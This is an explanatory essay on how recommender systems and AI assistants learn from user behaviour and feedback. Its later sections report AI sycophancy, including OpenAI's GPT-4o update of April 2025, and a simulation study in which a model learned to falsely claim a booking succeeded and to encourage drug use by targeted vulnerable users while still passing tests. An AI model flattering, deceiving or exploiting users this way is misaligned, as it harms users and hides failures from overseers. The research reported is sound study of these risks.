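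Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg tested the method in a series of online experiments with a film recommender, reported in *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction* (2016). In the first, they varied how diverse the lists were while keeping their overall quality the same. People found the more diverse lists more varied, more attractive and easier to choose from. Those lists might have been harder to choose from, because a thriller and a musical are harder to compare point by point than two thrillers are. In the second experiment, diversification could also make people more satisfied with the film they chose, especially when the list was short.

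In a further study, Willemsen and colleagues compared diversified lists with ordinary lists of the items with the highest predicted ratings. Short, diverse lists took less effort to choose from and were just as satisfying. An offline accuracy test would favor the ordinary list because its items have the highest predictions. *User Experience of Recommender Systems*, Knijnenburg's summary of this research, claims only that a small, diversified list makes choosing easier without reducing satisfaction. Willemsen and colleagues limit their conclusion to films. People choosing a washing machine may want ten similar models to compare prices.

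Designers have also tried to make choosing easier by changing the layout. *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces* showed 150 people recipes in a single list, a grid or several separate lists. Earlier studies had found differences between grids and multiple lists in choice difficulty and satisfaction, but this study did not reproduce them.

### How many options to show

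A company could test lists of different lengths and keep the one that gets the most use. The usual argument for this is that a longer list helps people find something better, until it overwhelms them and they give up. On that view, engagement and benefit rise and fall together, so the length that gets the most use also benefits people most.

Kleinberg and colleagues extended their scrolling model to show why this can fail. In the extended version, the user picks each item from a set of *d* previews, as on YouTube with autoplay off. She scans them in random order, and if one appeals to her impulsive side, she opens it at once. If none does, her deliberate side either picks the most valuable option or leaves. When each preview has probability *p* of tempting her, the probability that at least one does is

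1 − (1 − p)^d

The table applies the model to a viewer who wants five videos on average and is tempted by one preview in ten. As in an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, each video is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 to her. The time each video takes is worth 1 to her.

| Options shown | Chance that at least one tempts her | Average videos watched | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.1 | 7.4 |
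| 4 | 34% | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 21 | 89% | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| 22 | 90% | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Four options are best for her. With four, there is already a 94% chance that at least one video is worth 4, so further options add little value, but each is another chance to tempt her. A company that maximizes viewing would show 21, and she would gain almost nothing from her visits.

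The gap between the two numbers depends on these invented values and can reverse. A longer list can make a viewer more selective, because she is wary of getting drawn in and stays only for something very good. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which a longer list makes her watch less and benefit more.

The model leaves out the difficulty of choosing, so its argument for shorter lists holds even if choice overload is rare. The argument depends on how often previews tempt people into watching videos they would not have chosen deliberately, which cannot be determined from a count of videos watched.

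### Which list the logs would have picked

A service that treated browsing time as a sign of interest would have preferred Bollen and colleagues' list of twenty good films to their list of five, although participants' reported satisfaction did not clearly differ between the two. If people spend less time on choices they find easier, the same service would probably have rejected the short, diverse lists.

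A clearer case is the video service whose users clicked less when they got real recommendations than when they got random ones. Ranking the two versions by clicks would have put the random one first. Willemsen recalled on Recsperts that the team at first worried their recommender was failing.

Other kinds of behavior were better guides, such as watching to the end at the video service. At the jam booth, more people stopped at the larger display, but the smaller one sold more. In the experiment with 1.6 million shoppers, purchases alone showed that a list can be too long. The evidence on lists therefore casts doubt mainly on measures of searching, such as clicks and time on the page, and less on records of whether people found something. Even so, a purchase does not show whether the buyer was happy with it a month later.

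Two measures based on the same clicks can move in opposite directions. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* analyzed 3.4 million recommendations in a library of social science papers. The share of recommendations that people clicked fell as the library showed more of them, but the number of clicks doubled when it showed ten instead of one. The paper took the falling share as a hint that readers quickly feel overloaded. But a reader who wants one good paper will click once whether she sees five recommendations or ten, so the share would fall even if she found choosing easy.

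The same paper cites a story about Google, which the engineer Greg Linden reported in 2006 from a talk by Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive. Users had said that they wanted more than ten search results per page, but when Google gave some of them thirty, traffic dropped by about 20%. Mayer blamed the delay, since the longer page took about half a second more to load. So although the drop looks like a case of choice overload, or of people not knowing what they want, the users may well have wanted thirty results without the wait.

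## Letting users state what they want

A search engine can let each person choose whether to see ten results or thirty, instead of setting one number for everybody. Participatory design gives a few users a say before a service exists, and survey models estimate how people who weren't surveyed would answer. User controls let anyone change their own recommendations, look at the result and correct it.

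The simplest control is a button on a single item, such as "not interested". It is quick to press, but the software has to infer what the person objected to. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 people about how they deal with recommendations. One complained that a thumbs-down for one cover song on the radio service Pandora could remove the whole band from his playlist. A slider is more precise because it changes one named property of the list, though it only covers properties the designers thought of. Choosing a different algorithm changes everything at once, but people can hardly know what an algorithm will do before they try it. A written request can express almost any preference if the user is able to describe it.

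### Two experiments on MovieLens

MovieLens is a good place to see how a slider works. Around 2015 it ranked films mainly by predicted rating, with a little added for popularity:

score = 0.9 × standing by predicted rating + 0.1 × standing by popularity

Each standing runs from 0 for the lowest film in the catalog to 1 for the highest. Popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past year. A popularity slider changes the 0.1 weight, and the other weight shrinks to match. The standings below are invented.

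| Film | Standing by predicted rating | Standing by popularity | Score, popularity weight 0.1 | Score, popularity weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure drama | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| Recent hit | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.860 | 0.870 |

In an experiment published in 2015, Maxwell Harper and colleagues let MovieLens members adjust their lists in this way and compare them with the originals. According to GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, members found the adjusted lists more helpful for choosing a film and closer to their preferences. Most made their lists more popular, but a minority made them more obscure. Some wanted to keep what they had, and others replaced nearly all their top recommendations, so no single setting would have suited everyone. However, people tend to rate their own work favorably, so members may have overrated the lists they had adjusted.

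The other experiment let members replace the algorithm. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, by Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, followed 3,005 existing members who signed in to a new version of the site between November 2014 and March 2015. The site randomly assigned each of them item-based filtering, a matrix method or a baseline built on average ratings. A menu let them switch among these and a fourth algorithm, which relied on groups of films that a member said she liked. The menu replaced the technical names with characters from role-playing games, such as the Warrior and the Wizard, and a few words of description.

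Of these members, 748 (24.9%) switched at least once, and 539 of the switchers ended up with a different algorithm from the one they started with. The median switcher made three changes, and 63% of switchers made all their changes in one visit. One member made 7,296 changes, nearly two-thirds of all those in the logs. More switchers ended up with the matrix method than with any other, and item-based filtering was close behind. Far fewer ended up with the baseline, perhaps partly because the menu described it as "non-personalized".

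A year before "Behaviorism Is Not Enough", Ekstrand and colleagues inferred members' satisfaction from their behavior instead of surveying them. They treated the algorithm that people settled on as the one that satisfied them most. Choosing an algorithm and keeping it is at least more deliberate than clicking on a film. Members who switched algorithms were also more likely to sign in again a week or more later (83.4% against 54.5%), but keen members are probably more likely to explore menus and to come back anyway.

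The better argument for the menu is that nobody could have made the choice for members. Ekstrand and colleagues tried to predict each switcher's final algorithm from account age, number of ratings and the accuracy, popularity and diversity of the lists. None of these predicted it better than guessing the matrix method, the general favorite, for everyone. The matrix method also recommended the least popular films, although novelty had lowered satisfaction in the earlier side-by-side comparison. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar titles put people off at first and may please them later. But when Harper's members could adjust popularity directly, most asked for more popular films.

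### How much to ask a new user

The median member in the switching experiment had held an account for four and a half years. New users have no such history, so many services ask them a few questions at sign-up. Longer questionnaires drive people away.

In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Microsoft researchers Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) looked for questions that would be worth users' time to answer. They had 23 people pick favorites from 12 articles and 12 images and explain their choices. People mentioned feelings and associations far more often for images, while they tended to connect articles with their own activities and plans. The researchers used these explanations to build TellY (short for "tell why"), a questionnaire with 27 checkboxes covering qualities people like, things they do, things that inspire them and current goals, such as learning a language.

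They then gave each of 518 online workers one of four questionnaires at random and had them bookmark articles and images. They used a model to predict the bookmarks from the questionnaire answers alone. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Questionnaire | Median time | Reported effort (1 to 7) | "It should reveal what I would like" (1 to 7) | F1 |
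|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking topics, such as sports | 16 seconds | 2.27 | 4.64 | 0.30 |
| Ten personality statements | 29 seconds | 2.30 | 3.29 | 0.26 |
| TellY | 38 seconds | 2.26 | 3.92 | 0.34 |
| Rating 12 sample items | 55 seconds | 2.53 | 4.51 | 0.30 |

TellY took more than twice as long as ticking topics, but people did not find it more effort, and it predicted their bookmarks somewhat better. They had expected it to predict them less well, so people can misjudge which of their answers help a recommender. However, TellY had an advantage because its boxes came from explanations of the same articles and similar images. Bookmarks made a few minutes later are also a limited test of what someone wants.

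### From a written request to a ranking

No set of boxes covers everything. One film enthusiast wanted to be able to ask for a good film about food that would help explain an anthropological problem. He or she was taking part in a test by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, of a method that adds written requests to an ordinary recommender. The method keeps the usual weighted sum of predicted actions and adds a term:

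score = ordinary score + w × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

A language model could estimate that satisfaction by judging every item against the request, but a service with a billion items would need a billion judgments each time. CTRL-Rec does this work in advance:

1. A language model invents requests that MovieLens members might plausibly make, including passing moods, lasting rules and hopes of broadening their taste.
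2. Another language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit each request, which yields 220,000 scored examples.
3. Engineers train two smaller models on the scores. One turns a user's request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplied together as in a matrix model, the two lists should roughly reproduce the score.
4. The engineers compute and store the films' lists. When a request arrives, the software computes one new list and multiplies it with all the stored ones.

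If the request becomes (0.9, 0.1), a food documentary with the list (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.75 and a heist film with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. These multiplications take so little compute that the service can run them on its whole catalog, so the request can affect both retrieval, the stage that gathers candidates, and ranking. If it affected only the ranking, a comedy fan who asked for history might get the most historical of a few hundred comedies.

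In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of MovieLens members and measured how close one member's top-ten list could get to the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap, and adding requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the rest. A language model that could see the target list wrote the requests, so the simulation shows how far requests can move a list, but not how well people write them.

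They also recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight with filters and requests, in varying order.

| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to express preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
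| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in "interested" marks were not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improve satisfaction without reducing engagement, but with 19 people the study could easily have missed a moderate drop. The participants were film enthusiasts, some recruited from the researchers' own contacts, and nobody checked whether they later watched and enjoyed the films.

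Some participants were vague on purpose. One wrote a detailed request and then saw value in saying less, because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for. Another typed only that he wanted older films he would like. That request contains almost no information about his taste, so the recommender has to infer it from his past ratings or viewing. This is one reason Carroll and colleagues combine requests with engagement data instead of replacing that data.

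### A list of interests that users can edit

A request box also tells the user nothing about what the software has already inferred. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe a system at Meta that shows people a list of their inferred interests in ordinary words and lets them change it. It works as follows:

1. A language model processes a condensed record of recent activity and proposes interests, such as "reality TV".
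2. The software searches the person's own history for events that support each interest and drops those with too few.
3. The person sees part of the resulting list and can add or remove interests. The system stores her edits separately, and they override later inferences until she changes them.
4. For each interest, the software gathers candidates by text search, by similarity to the interest and, where she has relevant history, by similarity to items she engaged with.
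5. The ranking favors items that match a newly added interest and can reserve a few top positions for them, while filters hold back what she removed.
6. A counter tracks how much she has recently seen on each interest, so that the system can fetch more or ease off.

Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested, and 29% were passing interests. These errors are examples of the inversion problem in Meta's own data, and uninterested watching alone accounted for about one in twenty displayed interests. The problem may be larger, since users reviewed only interests that had survived the filtering.

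The list is short partly because Meta would rather leave interests out than show wrong ones. Guo and colleagues compared their profiles with reference profiles that a language model had written. Requiring three supporting events raised the share of retained interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but cut the share of reference interests included in the profiles from 46.2% to 28.7%.

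Editing interests changes the feed. The average user who added interests got a matching video for 79.6% of them later the same day. In a randomized test, switching off all the special delivery steps lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points, so users would have gotten matches for roughly 46% of their new interests anyway. Some removed interests still reappeared, even with a stronger filter that reduced reappearances by 11.8% compared with the existing one.

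What people did with the videos they had asked for is less clear.

| Instagram Reels shown to people who had added interests | Matching an added interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on feed controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more | |
| Time spent per video | 10% less | |

People liked the requested videos more often but watched them for less time. They may have asked for a feed they admire but don't much enjoy, like the Netflix members who gave documentaries five stars. Or the system may choose less well among videos on a new topic because it has no history to use. Guo and colleagues compare two sets of videos rather than two randomly assigned groups, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

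### Whether the buttons work

Instagram offers this list under the names Your Algorithm and Tune Your Explore. TikTok lets people turn a fixed set of topics up or down. Other platforms have tried written instructions. In November 2025 YouTube began testing a custom feed based on a typed prompt. In February 2026 Meta announced that people on Threads could change their feed for three days by writing a post beginning "Dear Algo".

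The best-known independent test is older and covers only buttons. In 2022 Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation published *Does This Button Work?*, a study of more than 20,000 YouTube users who had installed a browser extension. When someone rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals or, in a comparison group, none, and the researchers measured how often similar videos came back. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, a dislike 12% and "not interested" 11%. The figures depend on what counts as a similar video, and YouTube replied that it does not intend its controls to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. Even so, a person who presses "not interested" can fairly expect it to prevent more than 11% of unwanted recommendations. The same method would independently test the newer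 controls if volunteers added an interest or wrote an instruction.

Lazar and colleagues write that only a small minority of users typically use controls. Even on MovieLens, whose members are unusually committed, three-quarters did not use the menu for choosing an algorithm. Most of the people Ghori and colleagues interviewed said they do nothing about an irrelevant recommendation, and one admitted to being "kind of lazy about stuff like that". Given Mozilla's results, doing nothing is sometimes reasonable.

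### Clicks as messages

Some users who distrust the buttons, or don't know about them, steer the recommender with ordinary actions instead. One of Ghori's interviewees said he would pick the direct opposite of an unwanted recommendation, such as MSNBC to get rid of Fox News. Another, who had no cat, avoided searching for cat food for a friend. Others deleted their search history, refreshed the page until something better appeared, or used a second account for a while.

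Some users click to influence their recommendations, but the system records each click as interest in the item. For example, someone who wants neither MSNBC nor Fox News may click on an MSNBC story to see less of Fox News. Such a click is explicit feedback, but the system logs it as implicit feedback. Clicks that users deliberately withhold are a bigger problem for engineers because they leave no record.

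The interviews cannot show how common this is, because Ghori and colleagues recruited on Reddit, where people probably know more than average about technology, and relied on self-reports. Users also don't know whether it works. One user found that deleting searches did little but unsubscribing from channels helped. Researchers would get a better estimate by telling randomly chosen users how a recommender learns and then tracking their clicks.

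### How much a request should count

A service that collects both requests and clicks has to decide what to do when they conflict. In CTRL-Rec, a weight *w* sets the balance between them. In tests, Carroll and colleagues ranked all the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit with the request, and combined each film's two positions.

Suppose a Netflix member asks for documentaries but keeps watching comedies. One comedy ranks 1st by engagement and 40th by fit with her request, while one documentary ranks 30th by engagement and 1st by fit. Each title's combined score is *w* times its fit rank plus (1 − *w*) times its engagement rank, and the title with the lower score ranks higher.

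| Weight on the request | Comedy | Documentary | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 21.3 | Comedy |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 15.5 | Documentary |
| 0.995 | 39.8 | 1.1 | Documentary |

The order switches when the request ranking has a weight of about 0.43. In the Letterboxd study, that weight was 0.995. If engagement got the remaining 0.005, one place in the request ranking counted for as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. That makes sense for someone who has just typed a request and wants a film tonight, but it would be odd for a rule she wrote last year.

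Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually choose such weights by A/B test. If the test measures hours watched, and members like her watch more when the comedy comes first, the company will settle on a weight below 0.43. Her viewing then determines how much influence her written preferences have. CLEAR has the same problem, because a test that measures likes would favor the requested videos and one that measures watch time would not.

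Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set the weight themselves. The company's A/B test would then no longer determine it, although the setting is itself another stated preference. Designers still have to decide which signal takes priority, but they can make that decision visible, as CLEAR does in one case with its rule that an edit stands until the user changes it.

### Agents that choose for the user

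A person can also let an AI agent, software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, choose what she sees. Lazar and colleagues would like such agents to replace the platforms' recommenders. An agent would keep a description of her preferences that she can read and correct, search many sites and assemble one feed. They argue that it would not need a log of everyone's clicks because it could judge an article by its content.

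Abdollahpouri and colleagues doubt that people can delegate every choice. They argue that delegation works best when users can state their preferences in advance, the agent can verify the result, and mistakes are minor or reversible. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. A mistake about what to watch tonight is also minor, but people often find out what they want only by looking at the options, and an agent cannot check whether a film moved them. Abdollahpouri and colleagues would have the agent and the human choose a family's health insurance together.

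In easy cases, letting users state what they want would provide a better test than clicks. If a traveler asked for a nonstop flight under $500, the test would be whether the flight met both conditions. Critics of behaviorism had the least to complain about in these cases, because people already know what they want and can say it.

Agents will also change what logged purchases mean. If a user tells an agent to buy earbuds that cost less than $250 and work with an iPhone, the purchase shows that the earbuds met those instructions, not that the user likes the sound. Sellers may also learn to influence agents with inflated product data or hidden instructions, as website owners tailor their pages to search engines.

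For decisions that people and agents share, Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose measuring how often the user overrides the agent, how often she steps in and how long the decision takes. All three measure behavior. A user who never overrides the agent may be pleased with its choices or may have stopped checking them.

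## Does the critique carry over to AI assistants trained on user feedback?

The critique seems to carry over to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because developers learn from people's reactions whether an answer was good, and they train the assistant to produce answers that get better reactions. Users type what they want, so the software need not guess it from clicks, but a typed request does not show whether the answer was any good.

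Paid raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down under a single answer, which costs the developer nothing. Developers can also log whether people return, how long they chat and whether they ask for the same thing again. These logs are as ambiguous as viewing logs, since someone who asks three times may be fascinated or may still be waiting for a usable answer. In 2023 researchers at the chatbot company Chai Research set out to increase engagement by using signals from users' conversations to choose among possible replies. In their A/B tests, average conversation length grew by up to 70% and retention rose by more than 30%, which they counted as success.

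### From choices to a reward

To use paired comparisons, engineers train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, r. They assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r_a − r_b), and they adjust the scores to minimize

−ln σ(r_a − r_b)

over all the comparisons in which a won. This is the loss of Bayesian Personalized Ranking, with answers in place of films.

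Suppose people ask an assistant for its opinion on a short story they have written, and it can flatter them or be candid. Raters pick the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons. If g is the flattering answer's score minus the candid answer's, the average loss is −0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(g)). The loss is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The engineers then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original model. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(g/β), which here is 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the result for an assistant that flattered half the time before training.

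| Weight on the penalty, β | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, an answer that won six comparisons in ten becomes the answer nearly everyone gets.

The fitted gap is 0.41 whether most writers need encouragement or just enjoy praise and learn nothing from it, because the calculation doesn't measure whether their stories improve. If the same writers judged the answers again after a month and only 45% still favored the flattering one, the gap would be ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20, and training would push the assistant toward candor. Collecting more comparisons on the spot would only measure the 0.41 more precisely.

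### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI added corrective instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of two posts explaining the failure, OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the thumbs data and other changes, although each had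 looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.41 higher. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary signal, the candid answer leads by about 0.10. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer leads by 0.11. As with dwell time on X, changing a weight can reverse the ranking even though nobody decided to favor flattery.

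OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are mostly the kinds of reaction that the new training signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

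Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over behavior or personality problems even when A/B results looked good. It also promised more hands-on testing and an optional trial phase for volunteers. In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several default personalities.

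This history is awkward for critics who want designers to ask users more often, because a thumbs-up is explicit feedback, and adding more of it probably made the assistant worse. Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted users' stated wishes to correct what designers inferred from behavior. At OpenAI, a few expert testers had misgivings, but the company gave more weight to users' stated approval.

The critics can reply that a thumbs-up given seconds after a compliment is closer to a click than to a considered opinion. Lerman, for instance, recommends structured prompts and "deliberative instruments" for finding out what people value, and a thumbs-up button is neither. This defense is fair, but it shifts the critique from whether designers ask users for their opinions to when they ask and about what. OpenAI's claim that thumbs feedback was to blame is also only an early assessment. The company changed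 how the model used memory and fresher data in the same update, and its posts report no experiment that separates the effects.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in simulation how much worse training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could get. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used other language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had trained to be safe. In each round they collected conversations, labeled them with simulated ratings, and trained the model on the labels.

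In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to react badly when told about the error. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In another setting, people in a therapy-like chat wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

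Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement, and background notes implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater and cannot adapt to one person's weakness.

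The experiment shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness in users, but the researchers built that weakness in. They defend the 2% as plausible and concede that one of their other settings, in which a harmful choice turns out well for the user, is unrealistic. No real person took part, and the largest model they tried, from Google's Gemma 2 family, is small and old by 2026 standards. Like the simulations of recommenders that change their users' tastes, the experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

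### Do people rate flattery higher?

Experiments with people find that the critique carries over, up to a point. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people judge personal disputes, all by writers the forum had found to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

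In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. For half of them, the assistant endorsed their actions, and for the other half it did not. On seven-point scales, the endorsed group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Across all three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the assistant. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given the less agreeable advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given endorsement.

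Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because readers tended to take "neutral" answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat with sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity. In a separate experiment, users rated sycophantic and neutral assistants about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

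These choices conflict with what other participants said they wanted. When asked about a personal problem, they valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. They showed no clear preference between the two for practical advice.

Two further experiments suggest that making an assistant more flattering than it already is does not make people like it more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, with no assistant, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini written instructions to be more objective or more flattering. When a simulated user kept pressing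 for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the most flattering one. Participants in discussions and writing tasks rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

| Experiment | Versions compared | Which people rated higher or chose |
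|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing, disapproving | Endorsing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary, objective | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary, flattering | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Ordinary |

These results fit together if approval rises with flattery, peaks near the level of today's assistants and then falls. Cheng and colleagues matched their endorsing assistant to leading commercial models, whereas the more sycophantic assistant in the decision experiment flattered far more than any of 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to what users like best. Training on approval would produce that result, although the experiments do not show that it did. Naveed and Fain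 could have missed a modest gain from flattery, because with only about 50 people per version in each task, they could detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more.

Asking users specifically about sycophancy might reveal more than asking for a general rating. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who answered questions about sycophancy rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on it than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, people would rate the more sycophantic chatbot higher in about 95 of 100 pairs. Yet participants who rated only the general quality of advice often described sycophantic assistants as "objective" or "fair", according to Cheng and colleagues. People can also recognize flattery without objecting to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in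 Conversational AI* (2026) classed about 9.5% of online discussions as expressing serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, for example that it would validate harmful thoughts, while some users valued it as emotional support.

### Feedback inside the conversation

People often reply to a bad answer in words, so chat logs contain feedback that viewing logs lack. A user who writes "no, I meant the other Springfield" has said what went wrong. In 2024 Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend found such remarks in as many as 30% of the conversations they checked by hand. They extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from a million conversations and improved a model by training on them.

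A year later, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi tested whether a model learns more from the content of a user's complaint than from just the fact that the user complained. Using the content helped on a set of short questions that researchers had written, but not on longer and more complex ones.

Users who push back can also be wrong. In the test by Naveed and Fain, the simulated user pressed for an incorrect answer. A developer who treated every such objection as proof of a bad reply would train the assistant to give in. To use the log safely, the developer needs to know who was right, and the conversation often does not show that.

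### How an assistant differs from a feed

The strongest objection to applying the critique to assistants is that they mostly do jobs people have described. If someone asks for a program that sorts a list, she can run it to see whether it works. Her request may leave out a detail, but it narrows down what she might want far more than a click does. If the assistant is still unsure, it can ask her, which a ranking formula cannot do.

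Because it responds in words, an assistant can also be useful and flattering at once. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants first said which way they were leaning, and the ordinary assistant then offered 63% more arguments for that side than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings and closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with having no assistant. On tasks with a correct answer, it made them more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. This is probably because even a biased set of arguments included some that people had not considered. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed beforehand, 82% had predicted that the assistant would push people further apart.

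That evidence should reassure people who ask about investments more than people who ask about a quarrel. An investor who gets bad advice from a flattering assistant may discover the mistake after losing money, but someone who is told that her sister was entirely at fault may never call her sister and learn otherwise.

Even a clear request may also fail to serve the person who makes it. Zhao and colleagues mention a student who has ChatGPT do homework although the student wants to master the subject. The student gets what they asked for, gives a thumbs-up and returns the next week, so every signal the developer collects is positive. Business incentives can carry over as well. Lazar and colleagues expect recommenders built on language models to inherit the incentives of today's platforms if only the companies behind those platforms build them.

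The critique applies most to advice, emotional support and opinions on the user's own work, where users cannot easily check the answer and enjoy some answers more than others. It applies much less to tasks with testable results.

### What could replace the momentary rating

Developers could ask for feedback later, once users have seen how the advice turned out. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 by showing evaluators a simulated account of what happened next before they rated an assistant's advice on matters such as shopping or choosing a course. Assistants trained on these ratings served users' goals better than assistants trained on immediate ratings. However, real outcomes take time to appear, and a person who has had forty conversations in a month may not remember which answer misled her.

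Collecting feedback later is also not enough if users are asked the same question. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than the others did and felt better after them. But when asked about their real-life social contacts, they were slightly less satisfied than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. A delayed thumbs-up would not have captured this difference. The researchers had listed the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the finding needs confirmation.

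Written principles reduce the influence of ratings. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective version of their assistant to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, which raised its accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points. Participants wrote emails of about the same quality with it as with the other versions. But its users were less satisfied, so a company that chose between versions by A/B test could easily discard the instructions that improved accuracy. Principles also need enforcement, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic update.

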